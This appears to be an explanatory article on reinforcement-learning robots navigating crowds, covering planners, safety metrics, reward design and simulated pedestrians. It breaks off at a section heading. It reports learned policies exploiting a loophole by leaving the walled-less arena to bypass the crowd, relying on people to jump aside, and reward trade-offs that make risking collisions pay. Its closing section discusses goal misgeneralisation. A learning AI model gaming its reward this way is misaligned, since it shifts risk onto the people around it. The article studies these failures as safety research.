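# Robots that learn to move through crowds by trial and error, and whether they stay safe in new crowds

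## What it means for a robot to be safe in a crowd it has not met

Crowd navigation means moving a robot to a goal through a space where people are walking, without hitting anyone or getting stuck. Delivery, hospital and guide robots all have to do this. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) traces the work back to the late 1990s, when a tour-guide robot named RHINO drove among visitors at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn and another, MINERVA, followed at the Smithsonian. Engineers wrote the movement rules for such robots by hand. Over the past decade, many groups have instead let robots learn the rules by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which leaves open whether behaviour learned in one crowd stays safe in another.

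In a common test scene, a small wheeled robot, 40 cm across, must cross a square room 12 m on a side in which 20 people are walking. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this scene, built in the popular simulator CrowdNav. The robot drives at up to 1 m/s and has 50 seconds to cross. Each simulated person is a disc with a radius between 0.3 and 0.5 m, and may pick a new destination every few steps, so people turn without warning. The room is far from packed, with one person per 7 m² and about 7% of the floor covered by discs. The crossing would be easy if everyone stood still. It is hard because the robot has to choose a course through gaps that will have moved a second later.

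### How programmed robots cross the room

Many programmed robots reason about velocities instead of positions. For each person nearby, the robot computes the velocity obstacle, which is the set of its own velocities that would lead to a collision with that person within a chosen time horizon. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, give the construction. Shrink the robot A to a point and enlarge the person B by the robot's radius. A relative velocity that points at the enlarged disc, and is fast enough to reach it within the horizon τ, belongs to the collision cone CC. The velocity obstacle is that cone shifted by the person's own velocity:

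$$VO^{\tau}_{A|B} = \{\, v_A : v_A - v_B \in CC_{AB} \,\}$$

Suppose a person of radius 0.4 m is 3 m ahead and walks straight at the robot at 1 m/s. The enlarged disc has a radius of 0.6 m and spans 11.5° to either side of the robot's course. If the robot also drives straight ahead at 1 m/s, the two touch after (3 − 0.6)/2 = 1.2 seconds. To avoid the collision at full speed, the robot must turn by more than 23°, because the person's approach halves the effect of the turn. If the robot stops, the person still reaches it after 2.4 seconds, so with a horizon of 3 seconds a velocity of zero also lies inside the velocity obstacle.

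With 20 people in the room, the robot takes the union of all these sets and picks a velocity outside it. This works only as well as the robot's estimates of where everyone is and how fast they are moving. Wu and colleagues point out that people in dense crowds hide one another from the sensors, which makes the estimates worse when the robot most needs them.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) adds a rule that two agents on a collision course each make half of the smallest change in relative velocity that would take them off it. Each neighbour therefore rules out a half-plane of velocities, and the agent takes the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. In the example above, the smallest change is 0.4 m/s, mostly sideways, so the robot changes its velocity by 0.2 m/s and relies on the person for the rest. If the person is looking at a phone and doesn't adjust, the centres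 of the robot and the person are still on course to pass 0.3 m apart, where 0.6 m is needed. The robot recomputes at every step, but each correction covers only half of the change still needed.

The social force model takes a different route, borrowed from physics. Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, proposed it as a description of how people walk. Each pedestrian accelerates as if under a sum of forces:

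$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{v^0 e - v}{\tau} + \sum_{\text{people}} f + \sum_{\text{walls}} F + \text{attractions} + \text{noise}$$

Here w is the velocity the pedestrian would like to have, and v is the actual velocity, which is w capped by a speed limit. The first term returns the pedestrian to a desired speed v⁰ in the direction e of the goal, within a relaxation time τ (here half a second, and unrelated to the horizon above). Helbing and Molnár drew desired speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 m/s. Their repulsion between people falls off exponentially with distance. With their parameters, a person 1 m away pushes a pedestrian back at about 0.25 m/s², and one 0.5 m away at about 1.3 m/s², while a pedestrian starting from rest accelerates towards the goal at about 2.7 m/s². People outside the pedestrian's field of view repel half as strongly. These rules reproduce some familiar crowd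 behaviour, with opposing streams forming lanes and two groups taking turns at a narrow door.

Researchers now use both ORCA and the social force model in two ways. Each can steer a robot or serve as a pedestrian model, the rule that moves the simulated people around the robot.

### Freezing, and the turn to learning

Programmed robots have a characteristic failure in crowds, which *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called the freezing robot problem. Once a scene is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless evasive moves.

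One explanation for why robots freeze in crowds is uncertainty about where people will go. A simple predictor extends each person's current motion into the future, and its margin of error grows with every time step. A few seconds ahead, the regions where people might be merge and block the robot's way. If this explanation is right, better prediction should prevent freezing, and many researchers have tried to improve it.

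Trautman's thesis shows that better prediction of people's movements cannot fully prevent a robot from freezing in a crowd. Suppose the robot knows every person's future path exactly. The penalty its planner assigns to the robot's own path then depends only on the path's length and its collisions with those fixed paths. As more people are added to the same floor, their paths use up the free space, and the penalty for even the best path grows without limit. A row of people walking shoulder to shoulder is enough to force a long detour, although they would have let the robot through. In a Caltech dining hall, one of Trautman's robots hit a wall while trying to make way for people. The planner lacked a model of cooperation, which pedestrians rely on when they pass through crowds because others make room for them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also identifies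 rapidly growing uncertainty and missing cooperation as the two causes.

The argument is strongest at high density. Perfect predictions would probably be enough in the 12 m room, but Trautman's dining hall reached nearly one person per square metre, about seven times that room's density. ORCA can also freeze in dense crowds, for a related reason. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) observe in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* that in such crowds there is often no collision-free velocity.

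Trautman judged that a robot would be overaggressive and potentially dangerous if its planner assumed that people would give way to whatever path it picked. Trautman instead treated the robot as one more pedestrian and predicted everyone's paths jointly, so that evidence that a person isn't yielding gradually outweighs the expectation that they will. This worked well in the dining hall, but someone had to write the model of cooperation, and it takes a lot of computation.

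Learning could avoid both difficulties. A robot that practises among people who react to it can learn how much room they tend to give, and a trained network produces each command in milliseconds. The survey *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) says a main reason for the move to learning was that older methods relied on fixed models of human behaviour. Some groups combined learning with older methods. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicted the zone where a robot was likely to freeze, steered the robot around it, and left the remaining collision avoidance to a learned component. It reported over 80% less freezing in difficult scenes.

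### What changes between training and use

A robot's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next movement command. In reinforcement learning, the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts it over many episodes to increase the reward the robot receives. An episode is one attempt to reach a goal, and it ends when the robot arrives, collides or runs out of time. The reward is a score that rises when the robot arrives and falls when it hits someone, and the size of each change affects what the robot learns.

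This procedure does not constrain the policy in situations that never arose in training. The network still issues a command in them and gives no sign that anything is wrong. A difference between the situations met in training and those met later is called a distribution shift. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems in preventing accidents, using the example of an imaginary cleaning robot whose habits, learned in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. The paper also lists safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial without disastrous errors. For example, the robot should try out mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The two problems are linked in crowd navigation because training in a simulator lets the robot explore without hurting anyone but guarantees a distribution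 shift when it meets real people.

For a robot in a crowd, shifts arise in three places.

**The people** in a new crowd may walk faster than the simulated ones, keep together in groups, follow a different avoidance rule or be more numerous. The crowd can change within one building on one day. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a hospital corridor that is almost empty at night and holds up to two people per square metre at a shift change. The difference can also go unnoticed. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) relays several reports of robots that had a good record around their development teams, probably because the developers had learned to keep their distance without realising it, and then collided with visitors.

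A crowd can be new to a robot because the place is new. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) tested robots trained to follow one particular person through a crowd. One test moved them to a corridor 26 m long and 4.5 m wide with 20 pedestrians. The corridor was only slightly denser than the 12 m room, yet the success rate of every method fell. Walls remove escape routes and split the crowd into two opposing streams, so a change of place usually also changes how people move.

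A simulator can give the policy everyone's exact position, but a real robot is limited by its sensors and body. The robot that Yao and colleagues used located people with a laser scanner that turned about six times a second, and a person walking at normal speed covers 22 cm between scans. The scanner could also miss people altogether. Motors, wheels and legs add further delays and limits.

### A definition, and three cases that test it

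A claim that a robot "generalises safely" has little content until someone fixes what may change and how much harm is tolerable. A usable definition starts from a named set E of conditions, each a combination of people, place and robot. A policy generalises safely to E if, with no further training, it meets three requirements in every condition e in E:

- **Harm limit:** the probability that an episode includes contact with a person, or an injury that the robot's behaviour brings about, is at most ε.
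- **Arrival floor:** the probability that the robot reaches its goal within the time limit is at least s.
- **Burden limit:** the average extra distance or delay that the robot imposes on the people around it is at most b.

Safety has to be judged separately in every condition. A robot with no collisions in nine conditions and a 10% collision rate in the tenth averages 1%, which would look acceptable to anyone who didn't check the tenth. The conditions also have to be named. E. Yao and colleagues concede that there are too many possible shifts to test them all, so an honest claim covers only the conditions it lists.

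A robot that never collides because it never moves may satisfy the harm limit and the burden limit, but it fails the arrival floor at any value of s above zero. A milder version of this behavior is common, since a policy can lower its collision rate by waiting longer and arriving less often.

A robot that reaches its goal because people jump aside is harder to recognize as unsafe, since it touches no one and is always on time. The burden limit is needed because it is the only criterion that excludes such a robot. Francis and colleagues include a similar idea in their definition of social navigation, under which a robot should reach its goals without degrading the experience of those around it. A robot that relies on people to move could also hit someone who isn't paying attention. Yao and colleagues trained policies among simulated people who actively avoided the robot, and these policies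 collided in about 1% of episodes. When the people stopped reacting to the robot, the figure rose to almost 50%.

The most awkward case is a robot that people walk into while it is standing still. As the velocity obstacle example showed, stopping does not take a robot off a collision course. In the 12 m room, if people walk at about 1 m/s and ignore the robot, roughly one person will walk into it every six seconds (0.14 people per m² × 1.2 m of combined width × 1 m/s). These contacts count towards a collision rate, but they do not violate a guarantee that the robot will be at rest before any contact, which is what some safety filters provide.

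There are good reasons to count contacts that happen while the robot is stationary. Someone who trips over a stopped robot can still be hurt, and for Francis and colleagues, safety includes not inducing people to injure themselves. Excusing these contacts would also favour a robot that brakes abruptly in front of people. But people also walk into pillars and parked trolleys, and no policy can prevent every such contact. A fair compromise is to record these contacts separately and compare their number with how often the same crowd bumps into a fixed object of the same size.

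### Why no single measure is enough

Yao and colleagues define the usual measures as follows. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal within 50 seconds, the collision rate is the share with at least one collision, and the timeout rate is the share in which the robot runs out of time. They measure intrusion as the average share of time steps in which the robot enters the space where a person is about to be. The table gives their results over 1,250 test episodes for four ways of steering the robot through the 12 m room. SafeCrowdNav is an earlier learned policy. The figures for both learned policies are averages over three training runs.

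| Steering method | Success | Collision | Timeout | Time intruding | Mean path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social force model | 15.6% | 21.4% | 63.0% | 3.8% | 34.6 m |
| ORCA | 67.8% | 27.5% | 4.6% | 1.1% | 19.7 m |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1% | 10.9% | 0.0% | 14.1% | 12.1 m |
| Yao and colleagues' policy | 96.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 24.3 m |

The social force robot has a lower collision rate than ORCA, but it reaches its goal in fewer than one attempt in six. ORCA has the lowest intrusion of the four robots but the most collisions. The simulated people in these tests did not react to the robot, which probably explains much of that result, because ORCA makes only half of the movement needed to avoid a collision and relies on the other person to make the rest. SafeCrowdNav collides far less than ORCA but spends 14% of its time in places people are about to occupy.

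Success rate alone is no better a guide. The three outcomes add up to 100%, so a failed episode may be a timeout or a collision, and for SafeCrowdNav every failure was a collision. Timeouts are also ambiguous, because a robot can run out of time while frozen or while moving around. The social force robot's long average path suggests that repulsion from other people mostly pushed it around the room and that it seldom froze. Even in the best row, the robot made contact with someone in about one crossing out of 34, or roughly three people a day at a hundred crossings a day.

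Studies also define success differently. Zhang and colleagues report that their policy reaches the goal in over 99% of episodes and does so without a collision in 86%. Another study could call either number the "success rate". Neither rate accounts for the robot's speed at contact, so a brush at walking pace counts the same as a full-speed impact. Francis and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of results as well as the averages, because rare bad episodes matter most for safety.

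Intrusion comes closest to measuring the burden on people, but it misses when someone jumps out of the robot's way, because it compares the robot's position with where people actually go next. The jump is already part of the person's path, so the robot appears not to have intruded. In a simulator, researchers can run the same crowd again without the robot and measure how much farther or longer each person walks when it is present. They can't do this with real people, and Francis and colleagues report that many researchers consider asking the people themselves the best measure available.

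## How a robot learns to cross a crowd by trial and error

Reinforcement learning repeats a short loop. The robot observes its surroundings, the policy issues a command, the simulator advances the robot and the pedestrians by a fraction of a second, and the robot receives a reward. After a batch of these steps, an algorithm adjusts the policy. Designers shape the robot's behaviour indirectly, by choosing what it observes, what it can command, what earns reward and which crowds it practises in, rather than by programming how it should pass a pedestrian.

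### Why the practice happens in a simulator

At the start of training, the robot's commands are close to random, and it learns that a command was bad by hitting someone. Yao and colleagues trained their policy for 20 million steps. Each step in this scene lasts a quarter of a second, according to Li and Garcke (2026) in *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation*, so the training amounts to about 58 days of continuous driving. The finished policy takes about 17.5 seconds for a successful crossing, so that is enough time for roughly 285,000 crossings. Even if the robot had collided in only 2.9% of crossings throughout training, as it did by the end, it would have hit people more than 8,000 times.

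In a simulator those collisions hurt nobody, and practice goes faster because many copies of the room run at once. But a situation that arises once in 100,000 crossings still comes up only about three times during training, which gives the policy little to learn from.

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the original CrowdNav, in which people start on a circle of radius 4 m and walk to the opposite side. *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2022) made it harder by putting up to 20 people in the 12 m square, giving them random starting points and changing destinations, and limiting the robot's sensing range to 5 m. Yao and colleagues' test scene follows this version. The simulated people use ORCA to avoid one another but ignore the robot. Every agent reaches its commanded velocity instantly,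 and the room contains no furniture.

### What the robot observes and commands

At each step the policy receives a list of numbers. Some give the robot's position, velocity, goal, top speed, heading and radius. For each person in range, the list also gives the current position and the predicted positions over the next five steps, a little over a second. The predictions come from a separate predictor, which can be a network trained beforehand or a simple rule that extends each person's current velocity. Li and Garcke's list has 269 entries, which is consistent with nine numbers for the robot, twelve for each of 20 people, and one per person to mark whether the robot can see them.

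The list leaves out where people are looking and whether they are holding a phone. In *HEIGHT*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) defend this kind of omission by arguing that simulators reproduce gait and appearance poorly, so a policy that relied on these cues would learn from inaccurate versions of them. As a result, the robot can recognise a distracted person only by how they move.

In Yao and colleagues' set-up, the robot can be commanded to move in any direction, at any speed up to its maximum. The policy produces a bell curve of velocities. During training, the robot explores by driving at a velocity drawn at random from that curve. In testing, it drives at the velocity at the curve's centre. Such commands suit a robot whose wheels let it roll sideways. For a robot that has to turn before it can change direction, HEIGHT uses commands that raise, lower or hold the forward speed and, independently,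 the turning rate, which gives nine combinations.

### The reward, and a loophole at the edge of the room

Yao and colleagues' reward gives the robot 10 points for reaching its goal, subtracts 20 for a collision, and adds 2 for every metre of progress towards the goal. A robot moving at random hardly ever arrives, so without the progress reward most early episodes would give it no information about which way to go. Some versions of the reward also penalise the robot for coming close to people.

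Rewarding progress as well as arrival is an example of reward shaping. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, warn that shaping can change which behaviour scores best. In one well-known case, a robot drives in circles to collect the same progress reward repeatedly. CrowdNav's reward mostly prevents this, because moving a metre away from the goal subtracts as much reward as moving a metre towards it adds.

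Li and Garcke found another loophole. The standard simulator has no walls, so a robot can leave the square, drive around the crowd and come back in at its goal. This happened in 16.1% of successful episodes for CrowdNav++, the name later researchers use for the 2022 policy of Liu and colleagues, and in 31.8% for ORCA. ORCA receives no reward, so leaving the square is partly a result of moving away from people, but the reward did nothing to discourage it. When Li and Garcke added walls, counted touching them as a collision and retrained CrowdNav++, its success rate was 74.5%, compared with the 87.0% originally reported. Walls also make the task harder, so the loophole does not explain the whole difference, but it is still a reason to be cautious about any result from the open arena. Yao and colleagues' robot travelled 24 m on average in a 12 m room, and some of that distance may have been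 outside it.

### The price of a collision

The training algorithm does not add up rewards at face value. It multiplies each one by a discount factor g for every step of delay, so the same points are worth more now than later. The total that the policy learns to maximise is the expected return:

$$G_t = r_t + g\,r_{t+1} + g^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Together, the discount and the rewards set a price on collisions. Suppose the robot is 4 m from its goal and sees a gap closing between two people. It can go now, with probability p of hitting someone, or wait k steps until the way is clear. Call the value of arriving V and the cost of a collision C. Going now is worth (1 − p)V − pC on average, and waiting is worth gᵏV. Hurrying therefore pays whenever

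$$p < \frac{V(1-g^k)}{V+C}$$

Arriving earns 10 points and covering the remaining 4 m earns 8, so V is 18. The collision penalty, C, is 20. Li and Garcke use a discount factor of 0.99, and waiting ten steps takes 2.5 seconds. With these values the threshold is about 4.5%, so under this reward it is worth running up to about a 1 in 22 risk of hitting a person to save 2.5 seconds.

The calculation is only illustrative. It treats the progress reward as if the robot received it on arrival, ignores the time needed to drive the last 4 m, and assumes that waiting is perfectly safe. If waiting is also risky, the acceptable risk of hurrying is higher.

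A designer can lower the threshold by increasing the collision penalty or by raising the discount factor, which gives later rewards more weight. A penalty of about 1,700 points would lower the threshold to 0.1%. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 lowers it from 4.5% to about 0.5%. Researchers usually choose the discount factor to help training, but it affects safety as much as the collision penalty does.

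Older rewards were far more lenient. Chen and colleagues gave 1 point for arriving and took away 0.25 for a collision. Their discount reduces the value of arriving by about 23% over 2.5 seconds for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 m/s. Ignoring their small penalty for getting close to people, the same formula gives a threshold of about 18.5%. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward values.

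Knox and colleagues propose a related check for self-driving cars, which is to find the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally. Of nine published reward functions they could test, seven gave a higher score to a trip that crashed halfway than to staying parked. For all nine, the break-even crash rate was at least as high as their estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver.

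The same check works for a robot with an 8 m crossing ahead of it. Without discounting, Yao and colleagues' reward gives 26 points for success, −12 for a collision halfway, and 0 for never moving. It passes the first test, since crashing scores below standing still. But a robot that tries to cross would still score better on average than one that stays put, as long as it hits someone in fewer than 68% of crossings. Trained policies do much better than that, and Yao and colleagues also limit intrusions separately from the reward. A time penalty makes standing still score lower. In HEIGHT, the robot loses 0.025 points per step, so it loses about 12 points by standing still for a whole episode, more than half the penalty for a collision.

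If the collision penalty is very large from the start, the robot learns not to move. An untrained robot collides constantly, so staying still is its best option under such a penalty, but it then stops gathering the experience it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy gets better.

### How the policy improves

Most recent crowd-navigation policies learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It trains two networks together: the policy, and a critic that estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from its present situation. One round goes like this:

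1. Run the current policy in many simulated rooms at once, and record every observation, command and reward. Yao and colleagues use 128 rooms.
2. For each command, work out the return that followed and subtract the critic's estimate. The difference is the command's advantage, which measures how much better or worse things went than expected.
3. Adjust the policy so that commands with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, but only by a little.
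4. Adjust the critic so that its estimates match the returns more closely. Then discard the data and start again with the new policy.

Suppose the critic estimates a return of 12 points when the robot meets a person crossing its path. If the robot passes behind the person and ends up with a return of 14, the advantage is +2. If it drives into them, the return is −20 and the advantage is −32.

The caution in the third step gives the method its name. The recorded data show what happened under the old policy, and after a big change they say little about what the new one will run into. PPO therefore compares the probability of each command under the new and old policies. Zhou and colleagues give the standard formula, in which ρ is the ratio of those two probabilities and A is the advantage:

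$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and Yao and colleagues set ε to 0.08. Once a good command has become 8% more probable, raising its probability further brings no more gain in that round. The same applies to lowering the probability of a bad command once it has become 8% less probable. Even the collision with an advantage of −32 therefore changes the policy only gradually, and the robot may have to repeat a mistake many times before it stops.

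PPO maximises an average over all the crowds in training, so nothing in the formula enforces a harm limit in every condition separately.

### How networks came to represent a crowd

The policy network must also handle a crowd whose size keeps changing. An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs, and it treats the first person on the list differently from the second, although the order is arbitrary. Much of the progress since 2016 has come from better solutions to these problems.

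*Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduced CADRL, a method that trains on two agents at a time. It learns a value network that estimates the time to the goal from any arrangement of the pair. To choose a command, the robot predicts where each candidate velocity would leave the pair and takes the one with the best value. Most of the computation therefore happens during training instead of while the robot is driving. In tests with two agents in a 4 m square, CADRL took an average of 0.27 extra seconds to reach the goal, compared with 0.46 for ORCA. In larger groups, CADRL considers each neighbour separately and chooses the velocity with the best worst-case value, so it cannot account for how several people would act together.

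In *Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Everett and colleagues (2017) trained with several agents at once. Their network, SA-CADRL, processes every neighbour with the same weights and keeps the strongest response for each feature, so the order of the neighbours does not affect the result. CADRL's agents had learned on their own to pass on the right, but two agents of different sizes and speeds passed on the left. In SA-CADRL, a small penalty for being on the wrong side made the habit consistent. SA-CADRL could still handle only a fixed maximum number of neighbours.

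*Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removed that maximum with a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, here people from farthest to nearest, and keeps a running memory. The paper also identified a weakness of value networks. To compare velocities, the robot has to predict where everyone will be a moment later without knowing how they will behave. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) attributes much of its improvement in larger groups to weaker assumptions about other agents' behaviour.

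Reading the nearest person last amounts to a guess that the nearest person matters most. Someone farther away who is walking fast across the robot's path may matter more. Chen and colleagues' 2018 policy, SARL, replaced the guess with attention, a mechanism that learns how much weight each person deserves. The network computes a feature vector hᵢ and a score αᵢ for each person, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the weighted features into a single description of the crowd:

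$$c = \sum_i w_i h_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\alpha_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha_j}}$$

If three people have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79% of the weight and the others get about 11% each. The weighted sum works for any number of people in any order. In 500 test episodes with people who ignored the robot, SARL completed every one, while a version with a recurrent network in place of attention occasionally collided or timed out. But SARL was still a value network that chose among 80 fixed velocities and began by imitating ORCA.

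*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) dropped imitation and the need to know how others will move. Its network, DS-RNN, learns a policy directly. The network treats the scene as a graph, with agents as points and their interactions as lines between them, and uses recurrent memory to track the graph over time. It models how each person affects the robot but not how people affect one another, which is a serious omission if one person forces another into the robot's path.

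CrowdNav++ added the predicted paths and a second attention network for interactions between people. In the hardest version of the 20-person scene, it succeeded in 89% of episodes, compared with 64% for DS-RNN. When Liu and colleagues removed one component at a time, success fell to 77% without the attention between people and to 67% without the predictions. The drop to 67% overstates what the network gains from seeing predictions, because that version also lost a penalty for entering people's predicted paths. Better prediction would not have helped much. A version given everyone's true future positions for the next five steps reached only 90%.

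In its designers' tests on a physical robot, CrowdNav++ failed in three of 18 trials, each time by hitting a wall. Its training had not included walls. Earlier policies could represent walls and furniture only as rows of small circles, like people standing still, which worked badly. In tests by Liu and colleagues for HEIGHT, DS-RNN hit obstacles in 9% of episodes under training conditions and in 21% when there were fewer people and obstacles made up more of the scene. HEIGHT represents each person separately and all fixed obstacles together as a cloud of points. Its network also models walls as affecting people, but not the reverse.

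The policies of 2026 refine this design in different ways. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a transformer, a network made of stacked attention layers. The network receives only people's positions relative to the robot and has to infer their motion from memory, so a real robot doesn't need to measure velocities, which its sensors capture poorly. In a crowd of 20 where few people made way for the robot, the policy succeeded in 94% of episodes, compared with 82% for a version of CrowdNav++. Shen and colleagues also changed how the simulated people behaved during training, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the network.

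Li and Garcke changed the policy's output instead. A bell curve has only one peak, so if passing a person on the left and on the right are equally good, the peak must be on one side or in the middle, where the person is. A diffusion policy can represent both options because it starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a command. Li and Garcke's policy plans five velocities, carries out the first and then plans again. It begins by imitating about 3,000 ORCA episodes, much as SARL did, and continues training with PPO. In the room with walls, it succeeded in 84.7% of episodes. When the same diffusion policy planned only one velocity at a time, it succeeded in 73.7%, no better than the retrained CrowdNav++, so the gain came from planning several steps together.

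## Choosing the simulated people it trains with

PPO fits a policy to the simulated crowd, so the pedestrian model shapes the robot's behaviour as much as the reward does. Designers have four main options. They can program the simulated people to follow a rule such as ORCA or the social force model, move them with a network trained to predict pedestrians' paths, replay the paths of people recorded on video, or build a large simulator with varied scenes and full human bodies. Each option has patterns that real crowds lack, and a policy can come to depend on them.

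### Programmed people and their habits

In most simulators, people move by programmed rules. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier simulators, five of which use ORCA or the social force model. Both take little computation, but they produce different movement. When Yao and colleagues plotted the two side by side, the ORCA people turned more sharply and passed closer to one another than the social force people did.

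In *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured how much a policy depends on such habits. They trained one policy among ORCA people, one among social-force people and one among both, and tested each in 500 episodes of five scenarios. Of the two policies trained on a single rule, the one trained on the rule used in the test always did better. The policy trained on both rules beat them in all five scenarios. But unlike real crowds, each simulated room held only one kind of walker, because ORCA walkers move as if others will do their half of the avoiding and would have collided with social-force walkers.

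Where the simulated people are going matters as well as how they avoid one another. *KinematicRL* (2026) reports that a transformer policy trained only in symmetric scenes, like the circle crossings of the original CrowdNav, kept learning to wait until the crowd had cleared and then drive to the goal. The paper attributes this to people moving so alike that the attention layers never learned to tell them apart. Waiting works on the circle because the crowd disperses, but in a corridor with a steady flow of people the robot would time out. *KinematicRL* addressed this by varying the patterns of movement during training.

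Designers can also vary the people themselves. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, describes one method that randomises the radius, speed and time horizon of simulated people controlled by ORCA. Another method trains simulated people to behave in distinguishable styles by rewarding them when a second network correctly identifies each person's style from their path. According to the survey, crowds designed by hand may still lack rare interactions and unexpected reactions to a robot.

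### When people make way during training

The setting that matters most is whether the simulated people react to the robot. Yao and colleagues, whose 12 m room is the example used so far, trained their method in two versions of the room, one where people avoided the robot as they avoided one another and one where the robot was invisible to them. They then tested every policy in both versions. The table gives collision rates, averaged over three training runs with 1,250 test episodes each.

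| | Tested among people who ignore the robot | Tested among people who avoid the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained with an invisible robot** | 2.93% | 0.08% |
| **Trained among people who avoid the robot** | 49.52% | 0.93% |

A designer who trained and tested only among people who avoid the robot would see a collision rate under 1% and would not discover that it rises to 49.52% when people stop reacting. Every failure among people who didn't react was a collision, because these policies never timed out.

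A robot trained among simulated people who use ORCA can easily come to depend on their help. A simulated person who sees the robot corrects course at every step, so the robot can leave most of the avoiding to others even if it does nothing to help.

Surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that policies trained with an invisible robot had fewer collisions among people who avoid the robot than policies trained among such people (3 collisions in 3,750 episodes, compared with 35). The reward probably explains this, because it makes some risk of collision worth taking to save time. When people make way, passing closer to them is less risky, so the policy learns shorter routes that use up the extra room people give it. A policy trained with an invisible robot learns to keep its distance, and people who avoid it add to that distance.

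Training with a robot that the simulated people cannot see was already common practice. In 2018, Chen and colleagues used both visible and invisible robots and found that an ORCA robot failed badly when people could not see it, but never came uncomfortably close to anyone when they could. *Learning Crowd Behaviors in Navigation with Attention-based Spatial-Temporal Graphs* (2024) keeps the robot invisible so that it does not learn to drive straight at its goal while people move out of its way. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) and *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) make the robot invisible so that it takes full responsibility for avoiding people. The latter calls this "ghost mode".

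### A wrong goal or a wrong belief about people

A robot that drives into people who do not step aside may have learned the wrong goal, such as reaching its destination whatever is in the way. Or it may have learned to avoid collisions but wrongly expects people to move.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies the first kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation. This occurs when an agent trained on a reward R still acts capably in a new environment but scores low on R, because it behaves as if it were maximising some other reward R′. The formal definition also requires the agent's behaviour to be more probable under a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward than under a mixture of policies that pursue none. This requirement excludes agents that simply fail to act competently.

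Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, so moving right earned the same reward as reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the far right. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

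Crowd navigation has a similar ambiguity. If people always make way, a robot earns almost as much reward by heading straight for its destination as by also taking care not to hit anyone, so it could learn the wrong goal. But Langosco and colleagues treat an agent's capabilities as roughly its understanding of how the environment behaves, and its goal as roughly the reward it pursues. In the visibility experiment, people's behaviour changed while the reward stayed the same, so the simpler explanation is that the robot had a false belief about people, which is a failure of capability.

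*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses a stricter definition, which also requires that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new setting. A robot that has always had help from the people around it may never have learned to avoid them unaided. If so, its failure would not meet this definition.

Collision rates cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same crashes. The critic, which estimates future reward, could offer a clue. If its estimate stays high as an oblivious person approaches, training has led the robot to expect that the person will move. If the estimate drops and the robot drives on anyway, the policy has learned a goal other than the reward. This evidence would not be conclusive, since Langosco and colleagues found that the policy and critic of a single agent can learn different goals.

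The answer affects which remedy to choose. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of how the world responds should reduce capability failures, but can make a wrong goal more harmful because the system then pursues it more competently. If the robot's problem is a false belief, telling it which people are reacting to it should help.

### The cost of assuming that nobody is paying attention

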